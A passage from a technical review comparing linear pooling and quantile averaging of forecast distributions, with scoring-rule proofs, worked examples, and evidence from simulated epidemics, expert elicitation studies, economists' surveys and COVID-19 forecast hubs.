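Whether this is a fault depends on why the member's tail is heavy. The tail may reflect a real danger that the other members missed, or it may come from a bug or a badly fitted model, in which case the linear pool preserves a share of the error. Fakoor and colleagues object to letting the pooling rule determine the tail by default, especially when extreme events matter and members differ in how uncertain they are. They propose weights that vary with the quantile level, so that each member's weight in the tails can be based on past data.

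The difference is clearest when the members' ranges are bounded and don't overlap. Suppose one member's distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and the other's is uniform between 9 and 10. The linear pool covers both ranges. The quantile average is uniform between 4.5 and 5.5, so it gives zero probability to every value that either member thought possible.

### What the scores guarantee

Under either rule, the pooled forecast's CRPS is never worse than the weighted average of its members' scores, whatever the outcome. The reason for this differs between the two rules, as does the size of the improvement over that average.

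For the linear pool, fix a value x and consider the gap between each member's CDF and the outcome's step function S. The pool's gap is the weighted average of the members' gaps. The square of an average equals the average of the squares minus the variance, so

(F_pool(x) − S(x))² = Σ wᵢ(Fᵢ(x) − S(x))² − Σ wᵢ(Fᵢ(x) − F_pool(x))²

Integrating over x gives

CRPS(linear pool) = Σ wᵢ × CRPS(member i) − D

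where D = Σ wᵢ ∫ (Fᵢ(x) − F_pool(x))² dx. The quantity D measures the members' disagreement and doesn't involve the outcome, so one can compute the gain over the members' average before the outcome is known. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves the same identity for a wider class of scores, the kernel scores. This class includes squared error, the Brier score for categories, and the energy score, which extends CRPS to several quantities at once.

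The proof for the quantile average uses pinball loss. At any level, the loss as a function of the forecast quantile is a tilted V, which is convex, so the loss of the averaged quantile is at most the average of the members' losses. CRPS is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels, so the same inequality holds for it. Taylor and Meng established this guarantee for any set of weights.

Here the gain does depend on the outcome. At a level where all members' quantiles are on the same side of the outcome, they share one straight arm of the V and averaging gains nothing. There is a gain only where the outcome falls between the members' quantiles, so that their errors partly cancel. The running example shows the contrast:

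| Outcome | Members' average CRPS | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 7.44 | 6.72 | 7.44 |

The linear pool gains D = 0.72 every time. The quantile average gains 1.22 when the outcome is halfway between the members, 0.38 when it is at B's mean, and almost nothing when both members are far too low.

Disagreement also raises the linear pool's expected score, calculated as if the pool's own distribution were correct. Krüger shows that this expected score is the average of the members' own expected scores plus D. In the running example, the expected CRPS is 0.56 for each member and 1.28 for the linear pool. More disagreement thus improves the pool's actual score relative to its members' scores while also increasing the pool's uncertainty. This combination tends to make a pool of calibrated members too wide.

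These guarantees only compare a pool with the average member, so the best member may still beat both pools. More disagreement does not necessarily make a pool better, because adding a wildly wrong member increases D but also worsens the average from which D is subtracted.

The linear pool is guaranteed to score no worse than its members' average on the CRPS of the full distribution, but not on the pinball loss at a single level. Suppose two of three equally weighted members are normal with mean 0, the third is normal with mean 4, and all have standard deviation 1. The linear pool's median is 0.67. If the outcome is 4, the pinball loss of that median is 1.66, worse than the members' average of 1.33. The quantile average's median is 1.33, and its loss equals the members' average. For someone who will act on one quantile, such as a planner who stocks enough for 90% of days, only the quantile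 average guarantees a loss no worse than the members' average.

The distinction also affects systems that report a few quantiles. Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Verifier from the Past*, pool forecasts that a time-series model makes from altered versions of the same history. They compute a linear pool from nine quantiles per forecast and report nine quantiles of the result. They note that the identity applies to the averaged CDF but not to those nine quantiles. They chose this method anyway because it gave the lowest average error in their comparison.

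Only the linear pool has a guarantee under the logarithmic loss. It averages the members' densities, and minus the logarithm is a convex function, so the pool's loss is at most the average of the members' losses. The pool's density at the outcome is also at least wᵢ times member i's, so its loss exceeds that member's by at most the logarithm of 1/wᵢ. With two equally weighted members, the pool's loss is at most 0.69 higher than the better member's.

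A simple counterexample shows that the quantile average lacks the guarantee. Take two equally weighted normal members with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and let the outcome be 0:

| | Density at the outcome | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Member with standard deviation 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Member with standard deviation 0.01 | 39.9 | −3.69 |
| Members' average loss | | −1.38 |
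| Linear pool | 20.1 | −3.00 |
| Quantile average | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The quantile average has a standard deviation of 0.505, so it loses nearly all of the precise member's sharpness even though that member was right. Taylor and Meng attribute a logarithmic guarantee for quantile averages, too, to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, but this example shows that it can't hold in general. It holds when the members share one log-concave shape and differ only by a shift, because the averaged distribution is the same shape moved to the average position, and its logarithmic loss is convex in that position.

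The failure can be severe. For the two members with bounded ranges, if the outcome is 0.5, the linear pool's logarithmic loss is 0.69, while the quantile average's is infinite because it assigns zero density to that outcome.

### Which distribution is closest to the members

Each pool is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the members, but the two pools use different measures of distance.

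The linear pool minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to the members' distributions, where the squared distance between two distributions is the squared gap between their CDFs, integrated over all values. This holds because, at each x, the weighted average of the members' probabilities has the smallest weighted squared distance to them. Krüger proves a version of this for all kernel scores and offers the linear pool's centrality in this sense as a reason to prefer it.

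For the quantile average, the distance is a cost of transport. Imagine each distribution as a pile of sand, where moving a grain costs the square of the distance it travels. The cheapest way to turn one pile into another keeps the grains in order, so each quantile moves to the quantile at the same level. The total cost is

∫ (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))² du

over all levels from 0 to 1. At each level, the weighted average of the members' quantiles again minimizes the weighted squared distance. The quantile average is therefore the distribution with the lowest average transport cost to the members, known as their Wasserstein barycenter. In the running example, turning A into B costs 16, and turning either into the quantile average costs 4.

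Each pool is the most central under its own distance, so centrality can't decide between the rules. The transport view does show that the quantile average is a natural choice when the members describe different points along a path. In Cooke's example, experts give distributions for how widely a pollution plume will have spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, and someone needs a distribution for 15 km. Uncertainty should normally grow with distance, but a linear pool of the two distributions can have a larger variance than the one for 20 km, because the difference between the two places counts as extra uncertainty. The quantile average moves one distribution smoothly towards the other, and its variance can't exceed the average of their variances.

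## Deciding whether disagreement is noise or information

The obvious way to choose between the two pools is to score both on past questions and keep the better one, but often there are no past questions with known answers. Howerton and colleagues give the example of scenario projections, which estimate what would happen if, say, a new virus variant emerged. Nobody can check these directly, because events never match a scenario exactly. In other cases, the pool has to be chosen before any outcomes are known.

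For such cases, they propose choosing the rule by what the disagreement means. If members stand for rival possibilities, their disagreement is information about what could happen, and the linear pool keeps it. The quantile average removes the disagreement, which is appropriate when it is only noise because the members are copies of one distribution, each off by a random error. Shandross and colleagues add that in the first case, a member's weight is the probability that its distribution is the true one.

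In the running example, forecast A is centred near 0 and forecast B near 4. If A is based on a new law passing and B on it failing, the outcome will be near 0 or near 4, and a forecast centred on 2 will be wrong either way. But if both forecasts estimate the same thing, with errors in opposite directions, 2 is a sensible centre.

### A simulated outbreak

Howerton and colleagues tested this criterion on a simulated epidemic in a population of 1,000 over 52 weeks. Four models forecast the total number of cases and the number in the worst week. The models assumed average transmission rates of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. In one version, two models also assumed that recovered people stay immune, while the other two assumed that immunity wanes after 26 weeks on average.

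The researchers then considered ten possible truths. Immunity either waned or didn't, and the transmission rate was one of the models' four rates or their mean, 1.5. They simulated 1,000 outbreaks for each truth and compared the two pools by CRPS.

For total cases, the linear pool scored better than the quantile average on 84% of the simulated outcomes. If immunity lasts, nobody falls ill twice, so the total can't exceed 1,000. If it wanes, the disease either dies out after the first wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases, or keeps circulating, with 1,500 to 2,000. At a high quantile level, the models with lasting immunity might give 900 cases and the others 1,700, which average to 1,300. The quantile average therefore had its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a range that is unlikely under either assumption. The linear pool had its second peak between 1,500 and 2,000, the range that occurs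 if the disease keeps circulating.

The worst week comes during the first wave, before immunity wanes, so the models' forecasts of peak cases differed mainly because of their transmission rates. For peak cases, the quantile average scored better on 54% of outcomes overall and on 71% when the true rate was the models' mean, which implies that the two pools were about even across the other eight true rates.

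The simulation is only weak evidence that the criterion works in practice, because the simulated truths came from the same assumptions as the models. But it shows that, with the same four models, a linear pool can be appropriate for one question and a quantile average for another, so one has to consider separately for each quantity what the disagreement means.

In another version, every model gave equal probability to lasting and waning immunity, and the two pools were similar even for total cases. The choice of pooling rule matters less if members can include the main rival assumptions in their own distributions.

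### Calibrated members and separate evidence

Members can also differ because each has information that the others lack. All of them may then be well calibrated, but *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proved that a linear pool of calibrated members that differ is always underconfident, meaning too wide.

The proof uses the value of each forecast's CDF at the actual outcome. For example, if the outcome falls at a member's 90% quantile, this value is 0.9. Over many questions, a calibrated member's values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. If a member's forecasts are too wide, outcomes fall near the middle too often, and the variance is smaller. The linear pool averages the members' CDFs, so its value at the outcome is the weighted average of their values. An average of values that each have variance 1/12 has a smaller variance unless they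 are perfectly correlated, which for calibrated members happens only if their forecasts are identical.

An underconfident pool can still forecast better than any of its members. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, the outcome was the sum of one public number, three private numbers and some noise. Each of three members saw the public number and one private number, and made the best possible forecast from them. The variance of the probability integral transform values was between 0.081 and 0.086 for the members but only 0.066 for the linear pool, which indicates that the pool was underconfident. The pool's logarithmic loss was 1.92, against 1.99 for the best member.

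Krüger proves that the quantile average of calibrated members is generally underconfident too, though its expected CRPS under its own distribution is no larger than the linear pool's. In his example, the outcome is the sum of three independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, plus noise, and each member sees one of the three numbers.

| | Average stated variance | Actual mean squared error |
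|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4.17 | 2.83 |
| Quantile average | 3.50 | 2.83 |
| Forecast from all three numbers | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Both pools also get the centre wrong. If each of the three members sees a 1, each forecasts a mean of 1, and both pools have a mean of 1 too. Someone who saw all three numbers would forecast 3. In Krüger's simulation, the average CRPS was 0.96 for the linear pool, 0.95 for the quantile average and 0.68 for the forecast from all the evidence. Switching between the pools changed the score far less than using all the evidence did.

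*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) develops a theory of forecasters who share one probability model and disagree only because they use different information. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) extends this theory and argues that random error is a natural explanation for why repeated readings from a single instrument differ, but a less natural one for why forecasters do. On data from two prediction polls, aggregation methods based on differences in information clearly outperformed those based on measurement error.

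If members can pass on their evidence, a single forecast based on all of it is better than either pool. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that this is often impossible, because sources typically reveal their distributions but not the evidence behind them.

### How overconfident the members have to be

The advice can reverse when members are overconfident, as they often are. The linear pool adds between-member spread to distributions that were too narrow, which can bring the total width close to the right one. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools do well in practice. Overconfidence is common among human experts. Only about a quarter of the 530 experts in Cooke's collection of 49 studies passed a standard test of calibration.

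A simple model shows how much overconfidence it takes. Suppose n equally weighted normal members all state the same variance. Their central answers have errors with mean 0 and equal variance, and the errors of any two members have correlation r. Both pools have the same centre, whose mean squared error, as a share of a single member's, is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The quantile average has the right variance if the members' stated variance is this share of their actual mean squared error. The linear pool also adds the between-member spread, which on average is (n − 1)(1 − r)/n of a member's mean squared error. Its members must therefore understate their variance by that much more:

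| Members | Correlation of errors | Share at which the quantile average is right | Share at which the linear pool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 55% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 90% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 82% | 64% |

Calibrated members state 100% of the standard deviation they should, so both pools are too wide for them, as the theorems imply. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the linear pool has the right width only if members state about a third of the standard deviation they should. With a correlation of 0.8, it has the right width if they state four fifths. The linear pool therefore suits members that are overconfident and tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are fairly independent, averaging cancels much of the error, and the linear pool can be too wide even when members are quite overconfident.

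This fits Busetti's 2017 finding, which Wang and colleagues cite, that quantile averaging did better than linear and log pooling when the members had large biases. Biases in different directions partly cancel in the centre of either pool, but they still widen the linear pool.

Overconfidence can also vary over time. In the influenza forecasts that Shandross and colleagues studied, the linear pool did better in a season with an unusually large peak, when many models were too confident, and quantile averages did better in calmer periods. We may therefore learn little about calibration in the next crisis by checking it in quiet periods.

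### Interpolating between conditions

Sometimes the distributions differ because they describe different quantities. In Cooke's example, the experts' distributions are for the width of a pollution plume at 10 km and 20 km, but the one needed is for 15 km. The gap between the two means is a known effect of distance, not uncertainty about the width at 15 km.

Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances at 10 km and 20 km, and μ₁ and μ₂ the means. The variance of an equally weighted linear pool is larger than V₂ whenever

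(μ₁ − μ₂)² > 2(V₂ − V₁)

Suppose the distributions are normal, with a mean of 800 metres and a standard deviation of 200 at 10 km, and a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 350 at 20 km. The linear pool for 15 km then has a standard deviation of about 450 metres, more than at either distance. The quantile average has a mean of 1,150 and a standard deviation of 275, both halfway between the values at 10 and 20 km. For 12.5 km, the weight on the 10 km distribution would be three quarters.

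Cooke concludes that quantile averaging is appropriate for interpolating between distributions, but argues against using it to combine experts' opinions about one quantity. The interpolation still assumes that the distribution changes smoothly between the two conditions, so it would fail if, for instance, a mountain ridge at 14 km split the plume.

### Questions about the members

Developers can usually check easily whether members come from the same training recipe. If two reward heads share the same data, architecture and settings but start from different random weights, they disagree because of chance in training, which favours the quantile average. If they were trained on ratings from different groups of people, the disagreement may reflect a real difference in what people want, which favours the linear pool. When the cause is unclear, developers can train each recipe several times. If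 two recipes differ no more than repeated runs of the same one, there is little reason to treat them as rival possibilities.

Noise between copies isn't always harmless. Averaging n copies with independent errors leaves 1/n of the error variance in the centre, and the quantile average doesn't widen to include it. Copies trained on the same data also share its gaps, and averaging can't remove an error they all make. Strong disagreement between copies may mean that the data hardly cover the case at hand. The spread between copies is worth recording separately, because the quantile average hides it.

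If there are any past outcomes, the next thing to check is whether the members are overconfident. If their 80% intervals contain only half of the outcomes, the linear pool becomes more attractive, even for members from one recipe. One should also check whether members tend to miss in the same direction, since the table above shows how much this matters. Instead of changing the rule, one can recalibrate the members or trim the pool.

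The last question is whether the decision depends on a tail. If it depends only on the mean, either rule will do. If it depends on the chance of an extreme event, Howerton and colleagues warn that a linear pool used wrongly overestimates that chance and may prompt needlessly drastic action, while a quantile average used wrongly may leave people unprepared. If being unprepared is much worse than overreacting, that is a reason to prefer the linear pool when the answers to the other questions are unclear.

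### Pooling in two stages

The answers to these questions may differ between pairs of members. Howerton and colleagues note that members may fall into groups with similar assumptions, which call for one pooling rule within groups and another between them.

Suppose four members are normal distributions with standard deviation 1. Two come from one recipe and have means −0.3 and 0.3, and two come from another and have means 3.8 and 4.2. Quantile averaging within each group gives normal distributions with means 0 and 4, each with standard deviation 1. These are members A and B of the running example. Mixing A and B with equal weights gives the example's linear pool, which has peaks near 0 and 4 and a variance of 5.

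A linear pool of all four members has a variance of 5.07, so the first stage hardly matters here. It matters more when copies of one recipe differ widely:

| Members' means | Linear pool of all four | Two-stage pool | Quantile average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, 0.3, 3.8, 4.2 | 5.07 | 5 | 1 |
| −1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 5.5 | 7.25 | 5 | 1 |

The figures are variances. In the second row, the two-stage pool removes 2.25 of variance that comes from differences within recipes. But with only two copies of each recipe, the group averages are unreliable, so the two-stage variance of 5 is probably too low. More copies would make the averages more reliable.

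Grouping also prevents a recipe from gaining influence merely because it has more copies. If eight members from one recipe had means near 0 and two from another had means near 4, an equally weighted linear pool would give a chance of about 10% to values above 4. A two-stage pool that gives each recipe half the weight would give 25%. Weighting the recipes equally assumes that each is equally likely to be right.

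The order of the stages matters because mixing within groups and then averaging quantiles between them would produce a single peak near 2, a value that neither recipe predicts.

### When the source of disagreement is unknown

People who pool forecasts often don't know why the forecasts disagree. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that details of the models' assumptions may not be available, and that one set of forecasts may mix several kinds of uncertainty.

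The forecasts alone can't show whether disagreement is noise or information. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, study how to combine experts' medians or intervals into a single best guess for a quantity between 0 and 1. They point out that we can't tell whether the experts' information is redundant or complementary without knowing how it is related. In their extreme example, two experts each see one of two fair coins, and the outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Each expert can only give a 50% chance of a 1, whatever their coin shows, but someone who saw both coins would know the outcome. If the experts' information can be related in any way, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than always guessing 0.5.

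That standard is very demanding, and it concerns single guesses, not pooled distributions. But it means that any pooling rule relies on an assumption about why the members differ.

Howerton and colleagues suggest computing the decision under several pooling rules. In the running example, suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and fully prevents a loss that would occur if the value exceeded 4. The precaution is worth taking if the loss times the chance of exceeding 4 is more than 1. Under the linear pool, that chance is one in four, so the loss must be above 4 units. Under the quantile average, it is about one in 44, so the loss must be above 44. If the loss is 3 units, neither pool justifies the precaution, and if it is 100, both do. The decision depends on the rule only for losses between 4 and 44 units, and in that range it is worth finding out what A and B assumed.

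## The record with human experts

Results from two large collections of human forecasts conflict. In a long-running survey of economists, the quantile average outperformed the linear pool. In 49 studies where experts answered questions about their own fields, the quantile average failed a calibration test more than half the time, while the linear pool rarely did.

### Economists' forecasts

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists every quarter to forecast the US economy. For growth and inflation, each economist divides 100% probability among preset ranges, such as 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%. The bank publishes the average of these probabilities, which is an equally weighted linear pool.

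*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compared the two rules on these growth and inflation forecasts. The quantile average did better both where the linear pool was underconfident and where it was overconfident. The first result is expected, since quantile averaging reduces the variance. The second is surprising, because the linear pool already had too little variance and the quantile average had even less. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that the shape of the quantile average can make up for its lack of variance.

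The earlier example of two normal members with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 9 shows how that can happen. Suppose that the outcomes they forecast have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 7, and so a variance of 49:

| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 41 | 25 |
| Outcomes inside the central 50% interval | 17% | 37% |
| Outcomes inside the central 90% interval | 90% | 76% |
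| Expected CRPS | 4.15 | 4.04 |

Both pools have too little variance, and the quantile average has the smaller variance of the two. But the linear pool has such a narrow peak that its 50% interval contains only 17% of outcomes. The quantile average is less wrong in the middle of the distribution, and under CRPS this outweighs its short tails. This shows that such a result is possible, but the survey's result may have had a different cause.

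*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, covers forecasts from 1982 to 2022. Economists in the survey were overconfident about forecasts two to four quarters ahead, where their errors were two to four times as large as their stated uncertainty. They were too cautious about forecasts less than three months ahead, where they typically overestimated their errors.

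### How elicitation studies score experts

The contrary evidence comes from expert elicitation, in which analysts ask specialists to estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model to test such experts. In this model, the experts also answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.

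These percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well the true answers fit those shares. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula. If n is the number of questions, pᵢ the expected share of answers in interval i, and sᵢ the actual share, the mismatch is

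2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were correct. Analysts approximate it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, for example:

| True answers in the four intervals | Inside the 90% interval | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
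| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 |

An expert with a score below 0.05 fails the test at the usual 5% level. With so few questions, the test is lenient. The expert in the second row passes even though four answers fall outside the 90% intervals, when we would expect only one.

The test is even more lenient towards forecasts that are too wide. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contained every answer, with half the answers on each side of the median, would fail only if there were at least 38 questions, and no study in Cooke's collection had more than 21. Some studies also asked for the 25th and 75th percentiles, which make excess width easier to detect. A pool that passes is therefore unlikely to be much too narrow, but it may well be too wide.

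*Information* measures how concentrated a distribution is. For each question, the analysts take the smallest range that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, and make it 20% longer. They then compare each distribution with an even spread over that range. An expert's score is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the share of the range that interval i takes up. On a range from 0 to 100, with a median of 50, a 90% interval from 30 to 70 scores 0.55 and one from 40 to 60 scores 1.15. The score doesn't depend on units, so analysts can average it over questions about ice volumes and bacteria counts.

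### Weighting experts by their record

The Classical Model also uses these scores to weight the experts in a linear pool, as Colson and Cooke (2017) describe in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. An expert's weight is proportional to their combined score, which is statistical accuracy times information. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the pool the best combined score. Differences in weight come mostly from accuracy, because it varies far more than information. Across 33 studies, the ratio of the best expert's accuracy score to the worst expert's had a geometric mean of 890,000.

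A pool will naturally do well on the questions used to set its weights, so Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, set the weights with 80% of each study's questions and tested the pool on the rest. They averaged the results over the possible splits. The performance-weighted pool had a better combined score than the equally weighted one in 42 of 49 studies. The performance-weighted pool was less accurate on average, 0.43 against 0.54, but much more informative.

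Performance weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions the researchers held back. The tests therefore support performance weighting as a method more than they support any particular set of weights.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the experts in a panel, a thousand times per study. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, while luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

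### Results from 49 studies

Cooke compared three pools on 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions:

| | Performance-weighted linear pool | Equally weighted linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies failed at the 5% level | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Studies failed at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Mean statistical accuracy | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Mean information | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
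| Mean combined score | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Studies with the best combined score | 40 | 5 | 4 |

The performance-weighted pool has an advantage here, because it was tested on the same questions used to set its weights. Comparing the other two pools is fairer, because both give all experts equal weight. The quantile average has about twice the information of the linear pool, which corresponds to intervals roughly half as wide. It failed the accuracy test in 57% of the studies, while the linear pool failed in 4%. The test is easier to pass with wide forecasts, which helps the linear pool, but this can't explain why the quantile average failed so often.

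The quantile average had a higher accuracy score than the equally weighted linear pool in 11 of the 49 studies. In one, on Brexit and food, it scored 0.71 and the linear pool 0.11. It also had the better combined score in about a third of the studies. The average combined scores are almost equal because the quantile average earns a high score whenever its narrow intervals contain the answers. That is little help to someone who needs a pool for a single decision and can't tell in advance whether the narrow intervals will contain the answers.

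Two studies show how hard it is to tell:

| | IQearn | Puig-oil |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 | 6 |
| Calibration questions | 11 | 20 |
| Experts' average information | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Accuracy of the equally weighted linear pool | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of the quantile average | 0.45 | 0.0000000002 |
| Information of the equally weighted linear pool | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Information of the quantile average | 0.90 | 1.07 |

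In both studies, the experts were about equally confident, and some of their 90% intervals didn't overlap. In IQearn, the quantile average was more informative than the linear pool and still passed the accuracy test comfortably. In Puig-oil, it failed, with a score about as low as a forecast can get. With 20 questions, a forecast would score that low if, for example, 15 answers fell outside its 90% intervals, when the expected number is two. The linear pool did well because its intervals were much wider.

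Cooke attributes the difference to where the true answers fell relative to the experts' intervals, which nobody could have known beforehand. Across all 49 studies, he found that the quantile average tended to be less accurate when a study had more experts, more questions or a very confident expert, but the rank correlations were weak, between −0.09 and −0.25.

Cooke is an author of all these analyses of elicitation data, and he developed the weighting method that performs best in them. However, the data are public, and the equally weighted linear pool's advantage in statistical accuracy doesn't depend on his weights.

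### Averaged medians and pooled medians

The quantile average's median is the average of the experts' medians, which can differ from the linear pool's median. Cooke and colleagues compared these two medians as single best guesses. In one study, they asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the linear pools were close to 200.

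To see why, suppose that eight experts have medians near 200 and two have medians near 2,000. The average of the medians is about 560. If the two high medians rise to 20,000, the average rises to about 4,160, but the linear pool's median hardly changes, because those two experts contribute only a fifth of the probability however high their estimates are.

Over all studies, the researchers measured each error as a share of the true answer, so a guess of 300 for a true value of 200 has an error of 0.5:

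| Best guess | Arithmetic mean error | Geometric mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of medians, equal weights | 1,472 | 0.63 |
| Average of medians, performance weights | 279 | 0.42 |
| Median of linear pool, equal weights | 3.8 | 0.43 |
| Median of linear pool, performance weights | 2.2 | 0.38 |

Equally weighted averaging of medians has an arithmetic mean relative error of 1,472, nearly 400 times that of the median of the equally weighted linear pool, but a single question accounts for most of the difference. The 569 errors behind that mean have a standard deviation of about 33,300, which is possible only if the largest error makes up at least about nine tenths of their total. Relative errors become very large when the true answer is close to zero. If the answer is 0.001 and the guess is 10, the error is about 10,000.

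The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the errors, so one extreme case has much less influence. The linear pool still has the lower error on this measure, at 0.43 against 0.63. Cooke and colleagues call this a 46% reduction in error, because 0.63 is 46% more than 0.43. Measured from the higher figure, the reduction is 32%.

The advantage depends on using the median as the best guess. If the mean were used instead, the two pools would do equally well, because their means are the same. Weighting the experts by performance helped enough that averaging their medians did as well as taking the median of the equally weighted linear pool. Taking the median of the experts' medians would also limit the influence of a few very high answers.

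### Later work on extreme errors

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied 40 panels with at least ten experts and ten questions each. The experts' relative errors were so fat-tailed that their average didn't stabilize as the number of forecasts grew, because ever larger errors kept appearing. Averaging a panel's medians reduced the mean relative error by only 0.009 compared with picking an expert at random, and larger panels did slightly worse.

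Averaging helps when some guesses are too high and others too low, because their errors cancel. When one guess is too high by a factor of a million, averaging is almost no better than picking an expert at random. With ten experts, the average has about a tenth of that expert's error, and a random pick has a one in ten chance of having all of it, so the expected error is about the same.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should pool experts' distributions rather than their point estimates. Adding experts and increasing their diversity made pooled point estimates worse, but improved the panel's overall statistical accuracy when the experts gave probabilistic forecasts. The finding about point estimates concerns single guesses, but quantile averaging has the same weakness because it averages the experts' values at every quantile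 level.

Bordley responded to Cooke's 2026 paper in the same journal, *Decision Analysis*. Bordley combines several Cauchy forecasts by Bayes' rule instead of averaging quantiles or mixing probabilities. The combined distribution can have one peak, several peaks or a flat top. In some of these cases a point estimate with a margin of error is still informative, so Bordley partly defends point estimates, but does not defend quantile averaging.

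### Why the two records differ

Overconfidence partly explains why the quantile average failed in the elicitation studies, since only 26% of the experts passed the accuracy test individually. Averaging can offset overconfidence by making the centre more accurate, but the experts' mistakes were too similar for that to help enough. Cooke recorded the percentile at which each true answer fell in each expert's distribution, and the average correlation between experts was 0.39. If their errors are equally correlated, the simple model of overconfident members implies that a quantile average of ten experts has the right width if their stated standard deviations are about two thirds of what they should be. It is too narrow if they state less, as many panels probably did.

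But the economists were overconfident too, at least for forecasts several quarters ahead. A second difference is how far apart the members' distributions are. Cooke and colleagues report that experts' 90% intervals quite often don't overlap, and the quantile average can then fall in the gap between them. Economists fill in the same preset ranges, see the same published data, and learn every few months how their last forecasts turned out, so their distributions probably overlap much more. If they do, the two pools are more alike and quantile averaging is less risky.

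The scale of the quantities also matters. Growth and inflation are percentages that stay within a narrow range, but experts can misjudge the quantities in elicitation questions by a factor of a thousand. Averaging logarithms would then give the expert with the highest estimate less influence. Cooke's comparison averaged the values themselves, so it may understate how well quantile averaging can do on a suitable scale. However, changing the scale wouldn't widen intervals that are too narrow.

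Which pooling method does better can also depend on the score. Cooke's main test measures only calibration, while forecasting researchers often use scores such as CRPS. Nane and Cooke object that under these scores, sharpness can make up for poor calibration. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who is always certain of 0.5 has an expected CRPS of 0.25, against 0.17 for the correct distribution. That is only moderately worse, but the forecaster would fail a calibration test after a few questions.

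Their other example suggests that users don't always need strict calibration. Two forecasters give probabilities of rain from 5% to 95%, and each uses every level equally often. With the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. With the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34. Nane and Cooke treat this result as a fault in the score, but someone who uses the forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella would do at least as well with the second forecaster, no matter how much they dislike carrying one.

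The second forecaster is underconfident, however, whereas the quantile average in the elicitation studies was overconfident. Someone who trusts overly narrow intervals may fail to prepare for quite likely outcomes. The elicitation studies favour the linear pool, and they are the closer match for one-off questions to experts whose calibration nobody has checked. The economists' survey is a better guide for regular forecasts of a familiar quantity, where the members' distributions mostly overlap and past outcomes can show whether a narrower pool is justified.

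## The record with forecasting models

Researchers can score forecasting models on thousands of cases, whereas most expert panels answer only ten or twenty calibration questions. Even with that much data, neither pooling rule has done better in every case. The linear pool did better with epidemic models that were far too confident, and the quantile average did better with neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In a large 2026 test on time series, the two rules performed almost equally well.

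### Covid-19 forecasts a few weeks ahead

A forecasting hub collects forecasts of the same quantities from many teams and pools them. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes two American hubs that used different pooling rules. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub started in April 2020 and collected forecasts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Its ensemble combined 41 models on average between January and October 2021. The hub first averaged the models' quantiles at each probability level and later took their median instead.

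Two findings from Shandross and colleagues help explain these choices. A plain linear pool tends to produce intervals that are too wide over short horizons. The median of the quantiles performs about as well as a weighted average of them and is less sensitive to changes in individual models' performance.

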